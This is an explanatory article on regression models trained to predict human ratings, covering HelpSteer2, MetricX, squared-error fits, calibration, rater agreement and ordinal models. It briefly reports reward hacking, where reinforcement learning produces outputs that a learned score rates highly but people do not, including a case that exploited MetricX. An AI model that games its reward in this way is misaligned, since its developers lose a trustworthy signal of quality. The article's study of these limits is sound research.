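# Regression models of human ratings and their consistency with human judgement

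## Human ratings and the models trained to predict them

A regression model of human ratings predicts the number a person would assign to a piece of work, such as a student's essay, a translation or a chatbot's answer. Developers collect ratings for a modest sample of the work, fit the model by minimizing the average squared difference between its predictions and those ratings, and then use its predictions for the rest. The method dates from the 1960s. Companies now use it to help train and test AI systems that write text, where its value depends on how closely the predictions match the ratings and how well the ratings capture what people want.

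In a typical rating task, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA had people rate AI assistants' answers for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 in *HelpSteer2*. A 4 meant that the answer was extremely helpful and in the spirit of the request, and a 0 meant that it missed the point entirely. In one example from the guidelines, the user supplies a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" got a 4, while a full sentence with the same content got a 3, presumably because the user wanted one word. About 1,000 annotators took part. At least three rated each answer, and two more were added if the first three ratings were more than 2 points apart. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best. In total, filtering removed about half of all annotations and left 21,362 rated answers. To train a model to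 predict the ratings, the team added one linear layer to a large language model. The layer converts the language model's internal representation of a finished answer into five numbers, one for helpfulness and four for other qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the squared error between these numbers and the human ratings.

A prompt is the user's request, and a response is the system's answer. The system that produces responses is called the policy. It can be treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, so it may answer the same prompt differently each time. This lets developers draw several responses and keep a good one. Reranking means ordering a set of candidate responses by score and using the top one, and best-of-n selection is reranking in which all n candidates come from the same policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy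 itself, in many small steps, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. All of these methods need a score for every candidate, including the great majority that no user will ever read.

Preparing training data for a language model can require millions of scores. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), on a family of openly available translation models, describes starting with 1 million source passages for each language pair. A language model translated each passage twice, and the team compared the scores of the two versions to find passages where extra sampling might help. For up to 10,000 of those passages, the team then generated 128 translations each and kept the best. This process requires up to about 3.3 million scores per language pair. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), researchers paid online workers $0.25 for each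 judgement of a language model's answer, with a limit of two minutes per task. At that price, the scores would cost about $820,000 for one language pair and about $70 million for the 85 or so pairs that Google's team covered, and qualified translators would charge more.

Time is an equally hard limit, and annotators who work faster tend to find fewer errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares groups of annotators who marked errors in translated segments. Those working for WMT, the main annual competition in machine translation, spent a median of 34 seconds per segment and found 0.65 errors. More qualified annotators under nearly the same protocol took 2.46 minutes and found 3.34, and a third group, with a more demanding protocol, took 6.31 minutes and found 4.66. At 34 seconds each, 3.3 million scores would take about 31,000 hours of work. At 6.31 minutes they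 would take about 345,000. Better interfaces save some time. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), showing annotators three translations side by side cut the average time per translation from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. A trained model avoids nearly all of this work, since people rate a sample once and the model can then score as many responses as the developers generate.

### The rater function and the learned model

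Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback in text generation, give this arrangement a general form. They treat feedback as a function that takes a prompt and one or more responses and returns something: a number, a ranking, a written comment. With one response and a numerical rating, the function is h(x, y), the score that a rater assigns to response y to prompt x. This is the rater function. For the question about the pop song, h gives 4 for the one-word answer and 3 for the sentence. The learned feedback model ĥ(x, y) takes the same inputs and also returns a number. It has adjustable parameters φ, and training searches for the values that bring ĥ into agreement with h. A loss function measures the disagreement, and for numerical ratings the survey's example is the squared difference:

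L(φ) = (ĥ_φ(x, y) − h(x, y))²

If a rater gives a 3 and the model predicts 2.5, the loss is 0.25. If it predicts 1, the loss is 4, so an error of 2 counts as much as sixteen errors of 0.5. Training minimises the average loss over D_f, the prompts and responses that people rated. Those responses usually come from an earlier version of the system that the developers want to improve, and the average does not cover the kinds of response that raters never saw.

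Best-of-n selection picks the candidate y with the highest ĥ(x, y). Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average of ĥ, normally minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original policy, because optimising hard against an imperfect score can produce outputs that ĥ scores highly but people do not.

A single h is an idealisation, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge, since people score the same response differently. *TIGER* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, fitted a separate model to each rater. Two PhD researchers rated 2,000 ideas each, and three language models acted as further raters. In predicting the ratings of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, the model fitted to Haiku's own scores did 9 percentage points better than one fitted to the scores of another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. This is only indirect evidence about people, but it suggests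 that raters can have stable tastes of their own. A single model fitted to several people's scores will average out those tastes, because squared error pulls each prediction towards the conditional mean, the average rating that the response would receive.

### Earlier forms

Ellis Page taught high-school English in the early 1950s and, according to *Making the Grade* (Viadero, 1995), remembered spending weekends grading essays while the mathematics teachers had theirs free. Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964, and the first reports followed in 1966. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes a study in which at least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features of each, including length, commas,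 spelling errors and average word length. Multiple regression found the feature weights that best predicted the teachers' marks, and the predictions correlated with the marks at .71. In a stricter test, Page used weights derived from 138 essays to grade 138 others by different pupils. Correlations between pairs of the five judges (four teachers and the computer) ranged from .44 to .61, and Page considered the five indistinguishable for practical purposes.

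Page's program left out what he called "trins", qualities of intrinsic interest to a reader, such as aptness of word choice. It used "proxes", measurable features that tended to accompany trins, such as the proportion of uncommon words. The prox with the highest correlation to the marks, at .53, was the standard deviation of word length, which presumably no teacher was marking for.

Researchers later applied the approach to behaviour as well as finished work. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a computer agent attempt a task and signals approval or disapproval as it goes. The agent fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the approval action a will earn in situation s. After each signal, the agent uses the difference between the received and predicted approval to correct the model, then takes the action with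 the highest prediction. When the trainer gives no signal, the agent makes no correction, since the person may have stopped paying attention. Knox and Stone suspected that the trainer's own standard, H, changed over time, because people expect more as the agent improves. They also pointed out that Ĥ need not match H in value, because the agent behaves identically if both rank the available actions in the same order.

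BLEURT and COMET, two influential models of this type for machine translation, appeared in 2020. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the words that a translation shares with a reference translation. BLEURT and COMET are instead language models fitted to human scores of translation quality. Fernandes and colleagues report that metrics learned from human judgement track it much better than word-overlap metrics do. Other researchers later began using these models to improve translation systems by reranking candidate translations, which was not the models' original purpose.

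### Present uses, and the rival method

By 2026, one regression model may be used at several stages of the same project. An example is Google's MetricX, which predicts a translation's score on a scale from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). The scale imitates MQM, a protocol in which professional translators mark and classify each error and a formula adds up the penalties. Google used MetricX scores to filter the source passages and pick the best of the 128 translations, then as one of several rewards in reinforcement learning, and finally to compare the finished models with their predecessors, the Gemma 3 models.

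That last use is a little circular, but Google's team did not rely on it alone. The team also reported COMET scores and had translators rate the largest model on ten language pairs. The translators found clear gains on seven pairs and a decline on Japanese to English. The two pairs with German as the target language came out level, although the MetricX score for English to German had improved from 1.63 to 1.19 on a separate test set. The learned score therefore had the direction right in most cases, but it was not a substitute for human ratings. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports a less reassuring case, in which reinforcement learning exploited weaknesses in MetricX itself.

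*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that evaluation metrics and the reward models used in reinforcement learning do much the same work under different names, and that researchers in each field seldom read the other's work. Citations between the two fields make up fewer than 10% of the total.

The main alternative to a fitted model is an LLM judge, a language model given written instructions for grading a response. It needs no training ratings and costs very little. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost $0.083 and a GPT-5.2 label about $0.001. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Gehrmann tested whether CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, could pick the translation that people had rated higher from difficult pairs. From English into Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, compared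 with 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. From Chinese into English, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. In a second test, on whether a summary is faithful to its source article, a model trained on human judgements reached a correlation of .59 with the raters, while no prompted model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed .50. Stronger judges have appeared since, so the order may have changed.

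The two methods are also converging. Ordinary language-model training treats every wrong number as equally wrong, so a judge that answers 0 when the rater gave 4 does no worse than one that answers 3. *REAL* (2026) trains judges by reinforcement learning with an objective that accounts for the size of the error, as regression does.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers of AI assistants mostly train on comparisons, in which a person says which of two responses is better, rather than on numerical ratings. Even a smaller contract for comparison data costs about $500,000, he adds, which leads many newer teams to use AI feedback instead. An advantage of ratings is that the labour grows only in proportion to the number of responses, as *HelpSteer* (2023) points out, whereas the number of possible comparisons grows with its square. For example, four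 responses need four ratings but allow six comparisons. NVIDIA nevertheless collected comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later data set in the same series. A drawback of models fitted to comparisons, noted in *RELISH* (2026), is that their scores are typically meaningful only between responses to the same prompt.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, would use automatic scores to reduce the number of human ratings needed to compare systems, while keeping some human ratings in every comparison.

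### Two gaps, and the meaning of consistency

A learned score can be wrong because the model mispredicts the raters, as when ĥ predicts 3.5 for a response that raters would give a 2. More ratings, a better model or a fresher sample of responses can reduce this error. A score can also be wrong because the raters' scores differ from what people value, and fitting those scores more closely does not help. For example, slower annotators found errors that the WMT annotators who spent 34 seconds on a segment did not. If those additional errors were real, a model that reproduced the quick ratings perfectly would miss them too. NVIDIA's raters could tick a box when they were unable to verify the key information in an answer, but a confident falsehood that they fail to notice gets a high rating, which an accurate model will predict. Page's claim to have matched the teachers also depended on the condition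 that expert ratings "may be regarded as an acceptable goal".

Reliability is the share of the variation in raters' scores that reflects stable differences between responses rather than rater noise. Consistency, as used here, is agreement between the model's scores and the scores that raters would give, on the outputs where developers actually use the model. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, and call an estimate consistent if it converges on its target as the data grow. With enough ratings, a model may be consistent in the statistical sense, converging on the average human score for responses like those in D_f, and still disagree with the same raters about the responses of a policy that reinforcement learning has since changed.

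## What a squared-error fit recovers

### From ratings to a fitted model

Wang and colleagues published most of the settings behind their HelpSteer2 models, so their work can illustrate the whole procedure. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The team removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because it did not expect its raters to be competent in other languages or in programming. Each prompt received two responses from different sources, mostly three generations of NVIDIA's own models. A rater scored the two responses one after the other, so that the scores would reflect any clear difference in quality.

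Each response then has several ratings, but training requires a single target. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to each other and averaged them. Suppose three raters give a response 4, 4 and 1, and because of this split two more raters are added, who give 4 and 3. The three closest ratings are the 4s, so the target is 4, whereas the average of all five is 3.2. If the retained ratings still differed by more than 2 points, the team dropped the prompt and both its responses.

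The model itself starts from a pretrained language model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Its output layer normally turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with a linear one, which reads only the numbers at the end of the response:

ĥ_j(x, y) = w_j · z(x, y) + b_j

Here z(x, y) is the list of numbers at the final token, w_j is a list of weights of the same length, and b_j is a constant. The layer multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The index j runs over the rated qualities, so HelpSteer2 needs five sets of weights and a single overall rating would need one. Training usually adjusts the language model's parameters along with those of the new layer.

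Training goes through the data in small batches, which contained 128 examples each for NVIDIA. For each batch, the program computes the average squared difference between predictions and targets, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. NVIDIA went through the data twice and kept the version with the lowest error on a held-out 5% of the data. A sound test holds out whole prompts, since training on one answer to a question makes it easier to score another answer to the same question. The final figure should also come from prompts not used to choose the version, because the chosen version looks slightly better on the prompts used to choose it than it really is.

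Helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 average 2.87, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Predicting 2.87 for every response would therefore give a mean squared error of about 1.61, which is the baseline a fitted model has to beat.

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so Wang and colleagues combined three of the five predicted ratings: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of responses. The combined reward does not predict any rating that a person gave.

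### Why the best prediction is the mean

Take one prompt x and one response y. Let R be the rating from a randomly drawn rater on a random occasion, and let m(x, y) be the conditional mean, the average of R over all raters and occasions. If the model predicts some number c, its error on one rating is c − R, which equals (c − m) + (m − R). Squaring this and averaging over raters, which the symbol E stands for, gives

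E[(c − R)²] = (c − m)² + 2(c − m) · E[m − R] + E[(m − R)²]

The middle term is zero because m is the average of R, so the differences m − R average to zero. The last term is the variance of the ratings, which does not depend on c. That leaves (c − m)², which is smallest, at zero, when c = m, so predicting the conditional mean minimizes the expected squared error.

Averaging over all responses gives the general form:

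expected squared error = E[(ĥ(x, y) − m(x, y))²] + E[Var(R | x, y)]

Better training can remove the model error on the left but not the rater variance on the right, whose size in practice depends on how much raters agree. When several responses answer the same prompt, the squared error also divides into an error in that prompt's average and an error in the differences between its responses, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) set out in *Poolwise*.

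Suppose a response only ever gets the ratings 4, 4 and 1. Their mean is 3. Predicting 3 gives squared errors of 1, 1 and 4, which average 2. Predicting 4 gives 0, 0 and 9, which average 3, and predicting 2 gives the same average. So the best prediction is 3, a rating that nobody gave, and the average squared error cannot fall below 2.

In real data the three raters are a sample from a larger pool. If ratings across the pool have a variance of 2, the average of three has a variance of 2/3, so it typically misses the true mean by about 0.8 points. The error floor depends on the target. It is 2 when a model is scored against individual ratings and about 0.67 when it is scored against averages of three. Two published MSE figures are therefore hard to compare unless both are based on the same number of ratings per response.

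By the same algebra, training on each rating separately should give the same fit as training on the plain average if every response has the same number of ratings, but in practice the results can differ greatly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) obtained the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out, and trained regression models both ways. On pairs where the raters agreed which response was better, the average gap in predicted scores was 1.57 points for the model trained on aggregated labels and 0.68 for the model trained on all individual ratings. One likely reason is the method of aggregation. Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as standard, and a majority vote turns 4, 4 and 1 into 4, while their mean is 3. A squared-error fit recovers the mean of whatever targets it receives, so trimming, voting or filtering the ratings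 can change the result.

### What more data can and cannot fix

Statistical consistency means that the model error, the average of (ĥ − m)² over responses like those in the data, shrinks to zero as the number of rated responses grows, so the fit ĥ converges on the conditional mean m. This depends on enough data, a model class rich enough to represent the mean, raters drawn from the population of interest, and training data that cover the outputs of interest.

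**Enough data.** With few ratings, good predictions lie closer to the overall average than the ratings themselves do. Suppose a data set contains only three legal letters, with one rating each: 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.67, while all responses together average 2.87. Three ratings might be low by chance, so the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is a compromise:

estimate = w × (average for letters) + (1 − w) × (overall average), where w = n / (n + k)

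Here n is the number of ratings of letters, and k is the variance of ratings within one type of response divided by the variance of the true averages between types. If k = 3, w is one half and the estimate is 1.77. With 30 ratings that also average 0.67, the estimate would be 0.87. A language model does not compute this formula, but stopping its training at the lowest held-out error has a similar effect, because extreme predictions learned from a few noisy ratings raise that error. As a result, the model tends to score the best responses too low and the worst too high.

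More data improves the models. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, found this when they trained models on up to 186,000 responses from real conversations with chatbots. Instead of ratings, they used the user's next message, which a language model sorted into levels from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). However, less noisy ratings can matter more than a larger number of responses. The first HelpSteer data set had over 37,000 responses but only one rater for each, whereas HelpSteer2 is smaller and had several. The same 70-billion-parameter language model, fitted to each data set, scored the better response higher in 66.1% of RewardBench cases with the first and 88.8% with the second. The prompts and responses also differed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

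A squared-error fit can recover the conditional mean only if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it. Otherwise, the fit converges on the approximation with the smallest average squared distance from that mean over the training data. Page's essay grader used only surface features, so it could not have represented a teacher's opinion of an argument, however many essays it was trained on. Modern models miss subtler distinctions. Suppose that a model cannot distinguish correct dosage advice, which expert raters score 4, from confident but wrong advice, which they score 0. If the two are equally common, the best prediction for both is 2. Larger language models can presumably represent more such distinctions. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with one of 340 billion parameters, RewardBench accuracy rose from 88.8% to 92.0%.

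A squared-error fit recovers the average rating of its raters, which can differ from the average rating of the product's users. Suppose technical users would give a response 4 and everyone else would give it 1. If two-thirds of the raters are technical, the fit converges on 3. If only half of the product's users are technical, the average user's rating is 2.5, and collecting more ratings from the same pool would not reduce this error of 0.5. HelpSteer2's raters all lived in the United States, and the vendor removed the ratings of people who consistently disagreed with the others, so a fit to that data recovers the average of a fairly narrow group.

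In the *WildReward* data, users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, and those complaints became low labels. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on test cases where refusing was the right choice, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right choice. They also compared data sets of equal size and found that the one with ten times as many different users consistently gave the better model.

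The guarantee for a squared-error fit concerns an average over the kinds of response in the training data, so it does not cover other kinds. Suppose people rated responses of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the average ratings were 2, 3 and 4. A straight line fits these averages perfectly, so the model error is zero. For a 500-word response the line predicts 6, which is outside the rating scale, although raters might find such a response bloated and give it a 2. A more flexible model could fit a curve, but the data would not determine which way it should bend beyond 300 words.

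How much this matters varies. HelpSteer2 contains no prompts with code, yet the 70-billion-parameter model scored 90.7% on RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues suggest that skill at recognising factually correct answers carried over. In *ORCA*, Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to human ratings of answers to questions about audio clips. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the average human rating on benchmarks that had supplied training data, and a slightly lower 0.85 on an unseen benchmark. In both cases, though, the new responses came from ordinary systems, and nobody had selected the responses or trained the systems to score well on the fitted model.

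### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all responses that it scores s, the human ratings average s, or E[R | ĥ = s] = s. Developers can check this by binning held-out responses by predicted score and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the average rating.

The exact conditional mean always passes. Collect all the responses for which m(x, y) = s. By the definition of m, the ratings of each one average s, so the ratings of the whole group average s as well:

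E[R | m = s] = E[ E[R | x, y] | m = s ] = E[m | m = s] = s

A calibrated model can still be useless. One that predicts the mean rating, 2.87, for every HelpSteer2 response is perfectly calibrated on that data set. Calibration also depends on the mix of responses. For example, if raters give poems 4 and business letters 2, a model that gives 3 to both is calibrated on equal numbers of each. On a service where users mostly ask for letters, responses with a predicted 3 will have an average rating close to 2.

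Predictions pulled towards the average can still be calibrated. If 1.77 was the best available compromise for legal letters, the ratings of responses with that prediction will average 1.77. The pull becomes visible when responses are grouped by their conditional mean instead of by their prediction. If a model cannot tell some of the responses whose conditional mean is 4, the top of the scale, from ordinary ones, it will predict about 3 for those. It cannot make up for this by predicting 5 for others, since no group of responses has ratings that average 5. Its predictions for the best responses therefore average less than 4, and comparing an excellent system with an ordinary one by their predicted scores will probably understate the difference.

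Peng and colleagues use "calibration" in a related sense for comparisons, where it means that the larger the gap between two responses' scores, the more likely the higher-scoring one is to be better.

### What a single number leaves out

A response rated 4, 4, 0 and 0 has the same mean rating, 2, as one rated 2, 2, 2 and 2. A perfect squared-error fit therefore gives both responses a score of 2, even though half the raters thought the first one excellent and the other half thought it worthless. The difference shows up only in the remaining squared error, which averages 4 for the first response and 0 for the second.

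Sedláček and colleagues give two real examples of rated answers. One audio clip featured trumpets, trombones and tubas, and an answer that named only the trumpets and trombones was rated 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. In the other clip, an over-the-top drum solo was meant to be funny, and an answer that attributed the humour to a clown was rated 1, 3, 3 and 5. The mean ratings were 3.4 and 3.0, but the variances were 0.3 and 2.7.

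Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In the examples they analysed by hand, most disagreements had causes other than error, such as a vague prompt or different tastes in length and formatting. One prompt read "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and the two responses interpreted it in different but reasonable ways. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could flag the pairs that had sharply divided the raters. For an ordinary regression model, they treated a small gap between the two predicted scores as the sign of division. The test measures how often a divided pair ranks above an undivided one, so chance is 0.5. The regression models scored 0.48 or 0.49, and training on all individual ratings instead of aggregated labels did not help. A model that predicted the probability of each of the five possible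 ratings scored 0.65, which is better but still far from reliable. It was only slightly less accurate at picking the response that raters preferred, at 65.9% compared with 67.5% for the better regression model.

Another option is to regress the variance directly. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, compared this with predicting the whole distribution of ratings, on three data sets of offensive, hateful and toxic comments. The two approaches came out about level. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was roughly 0.4 for the offensive and hateful comments and 0.3 for the toxic ones. Part of the shortfall may lie in the target, since a variance computed from four or five ratings is itself very noisy. They also measured outright opposition with an index:

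index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The three terms are the shares of raters at the bottom, top and middle of the scale. Ratings of 4, 4, 0 and 0 give a score of 1, and four ratings of 2 give a score of 0. The most polarised comments were the hardest to predict, and the models often underestimated how polarised those comments were.

The mean is enough for a developer who wants the highest average rating, but a developer who would rather have a response that everyone finds adequate than one that a quarter of users find harmful also needs to know how much ratings vary.

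### Ordered categories and whole distributions

Squared error treats the five rating categories as equally spaced numbers, so a step from 0 to 1 counts as much as a step from 3 to 4, but the ratings only give an order. In NVIDIA's guidelines a 1 is "borderline unhelpful" and a 2 is "partially helpful", and nothing shows that this step is the same size as the others. The assumption of equal spacing can change which response scores higher. Suppose two raters give response A a 4 and a 1, and response B a 2 and a 2. A has the higher mean, 2.5 to 2. But if the step from 1 to 2 is worth three times as much to users as any other step, the categories sit at 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6, and B has the higher mean, 4 to 3.5.

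Statisticians have long objected to equal spacing. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper about research on how people use computers, cites Liddell and Kruschke's argument that averaging many such ratings does not make the spacing equal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the resulting errors can reverse estimated effects and that more data will not correct them. The point about more data is consistent with the proof above, because more data only brings the fit closer to the mean of the numbers as the developers coded them.

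Ordinal regression avoids the assumption by learning the spacing. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe the standard version, the ordered logit model. The model gives each response a position s on a line, and training also learns thresholds ζ that cut the line into categories. The probability of a rating of k or lower is

P(R ≤ k) = σ(ζ_k − s), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

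On a scale from 0 to 4, if the thresholds are −2, −1, 0.5 and 3 and a response has s = 1, the probabilities of the ratings 0 to 4 are about 5%, 7%, 26%, 50% and 12%. The rating 3 covers a wide interval, from 0.5 to 3, while the rating 1 covers a narrow one, from −2 to −1. But because each response has only one position on the line, the model cannot give the polarised response and the uniformly mediocre one different distributions without also giving them different scores.

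Afsharrad and colleagues applied the method to graded comparisons, such as a person's judgement that one response is "slightly better" than another. They reported that it did as well as or better than existing methods, and that it predicted a grade within one step of the true one about 85% of the time.

The same kind of model can include the raters. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends one that also estimates each rater's severity and adjusts for it before assigning a category. This matters when a lenient rater scores most of one system's responses, which would raise that system's plain average.

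Peng and colleagues trained *WildReward* with an ordinal loss. In place of one squared error, the model learns three yes-or-no questions for its four levels: whether the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The final score adds up the answers:

score = 1 + P(R > 1) + P(R > 2) + P(R > 3)

Peng and colleagues prefer the ordinal loss to ordinary regression partly because it does not assume uniform intervals. Training does not, but the score does, because it is the expected value of R with the levels numbered 1 to 4. If the three probabilities are exact, the score is the conditional mean, which squared error would also have recovered. The ordinal loss may learn better from limited data, and it keeps the probabilities available for other uses. But anyone who needs a single number to rank responses must still decide how far apart the levels are.

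Some methods use a flexible family of curves instead. Sedláček and colleagues had the linear layer output two numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 that can have one peak or, if opinion is polarised, one at each end. For the answers about the brass band and the drum solo, the model predicted variances of 0.4 and 1.7, correctly identifying the drum solo answer as the more divisive. Wang and colleagues also used a Beta distribution to convert their regression scores into probabilities, but they fixed α + β at 24 to match their training data, which they had already filtered for agreement. This gives every response with a predicted score of 2 a standard deviation of 0.4 points, however much people would disagree about it.

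Quantile regression predicts several points of the distribution, such as the value below which 10% of ratings fall. It replaces squared error with the pinball loss, which penalizes guesses that are too high and too low differently. For the 90% point, a guess that is too low is penalized nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up until only a tenth of ratings lie above it. With equal penalties, the best prediction is the median, which is 4 for ratings of 4, 4 and 1, while squared error gives 3. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) includes a baseline that uses a linear layer with 11 outputs, one per quantile, to predict the chance that a partly written mathematical solution will succeed. Each output trains independently, so the predicted 30% point can end up above the 40% point. Quantiles are also rather coarse on a five-category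 rating scale, since they jump from one whole number to the next.

Models can learn a distribution over ratings from human comparisons alone, without any ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model assign a probability to each possible score for a response. Training raises the probability that the response people preferred gets the higher score. The version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% accuracy on four benchmarks. A 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response, averaged 68.6%. The underlying language models differ, so the distribution may not explain the whole gap. Comparisons alone do not fix what a given score means, so the developers added labels of good, normal and bad to tie the scores to absolute quality. With these labels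 the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 73.9%, no better overall than without them.

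## How far raters agree, and the limit this sets for any model

In a data set on how well AI answers follow instructions, three people rated each answer. All three gave the same score to only 25.9% of the answers, and all three gave different scores to 20.9%, according to *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026). When three raters give three different scores, a single prediction can match at most one of them. How far raters agree with one another therefore limits how far any model can agree with them.

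### Measures of agreement

The share of identical scores is a poor measure of agreement because luck can make it high. If two raters each give a 3 to nine answers in ten without reading them, they will agree more than 80% of the time. The usual statistics therefore compare the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha does this for any number of raters:

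α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical ratings, D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same response, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data set, whatever responses they belong to. Suppose two raters score four responses and give the pairs 4 and 4, 3 and 2, 1 and 1, and 0 and 1. The average squared difference is 0.5 within pairs and 4.57 across all eight ratings, so alpha is 0.89. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means that two ratings of the same response are, on average, no closer than two ratings picked at random.

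Quadratic-weighted kappa, common in essay scoring, compares two raters:

κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, where w_ij = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

O_ij is the share of responses to which one rater gave score i and the other gave score j. E_ij is the share that chance would produce if each rater handed out the same mix of scores without regard to the response. N is the number of categories. On a five-category scale, a disagreement between 0 and 4 has a weight of 1 and a disagreement between 0 and 1 has a weight of 1/16. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of software from the testing organisation ETS, gives a formula that also works for scores with decimals:

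κ = 2 Cov(A, B) / (Var(A) + Var(B) + (mean of A − mean of B)²)

Quadratically weighted kappa, unlike correlation, falls when one rater scores consistently lower than another. If rater B always scores one point below rater A, and each rater's scores have a variance of 1, the correlation is 1 but kappa is 2/3.

Researchers can apply the same statistics to one person's ratings by showing that person some responses twice. Low self-agreement suggests carelessness, fatigue or uncertainty. When raters agree with themselves but not with each other, this suggests stable differences in their standards or taste.

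Agreement varies widely with the task. On recent translations, three annotators in *M-GATE* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.69, giving identical scores 51% of the time and scores within one point 79% of the time. Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer2, initially had a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence. The kappa for coherence may be low because the responses hardly differed, rather than because the raters were careless. Nearly all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4 in the finished data, and when responses are this similar, small disagreements between raters can bring kappa close to zero.

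### Rating and comparing 800 translations

An early experiment examined how the reliability of human ratings affects a translation system trained on them. Attempts to improve a system with about 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shop had gone badly, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) therefore collected ratings under controlled conditions and asked whether people are more consistent when they score single translations or when they compare two.

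Two systems, one general and the other adapted to talks, translated each sentence from a set of German TED talks into English. Kreutzer and colleagues picked 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed most in how closely they matched a reference translation. Sixteen students fluent in both languages rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen others saw the pairs and chose the better translation or stated no preference. Neither group saw the reference. To measure self-agreement, the team showed 200 translations, or 100 pairs, again later in the task.

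| | Alpha between raters | Average alpha with oneself | Alpha between the most self-consistent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 | |
| Five-point ratings, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.51 (8 of 16 raters) |
| Pairwise choices | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.39 (5 of 14 raters) |

Standardising means subtracting each rater's own average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, which removes differences in severity and in the use of the scale. It raised agreement between raters by a statistically significant amount. Raters' self-agreement did not differ significantly between ratings and choices (p = 0.16), so comparing was not clearly more reliable than rating, although participants found it slightly easier.

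Keeping only the most self-consistent raters raised agreement between raters much more, particularly for the ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that pairs are hard to judge when both translations have similar flaws, and that standardising cannot remove a person's habits in making choices. The cut-offs left only eight and five people, and the team seems to have chosen them from plots of agreement against the threshold, so new raters might show a smaller gain.

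The team then standardised the ratings, averaged them across raters and fitted a small neural network to the averages by minimising squared error. To keep the network from memorising the 800 translations, they trained it mostly on other translations with automatic scores. They trained a second network on the pairwise choices, using a Bradley–Terry model. They tested both networks on 1,314 new translations by measuring how well the scores tracked the translation edit rate, the amount of editing needed to turn a translation into the reference. A good network should give low scores to translations that need many edits, so the correlation should be negative. The rank correlation was −0.22 for the regression network and −0.13 for the pairwise one.

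Rater noise was probably not the main reason both correlations are weak. A regression network trained on automatic scores for the same translations, with no human noise, reached only −0.26. Using the eight self-consistent raters changed the correlation from −0.22 to −0.23. Because there were so few examples, a larger sample would probably have helped more than better raters.

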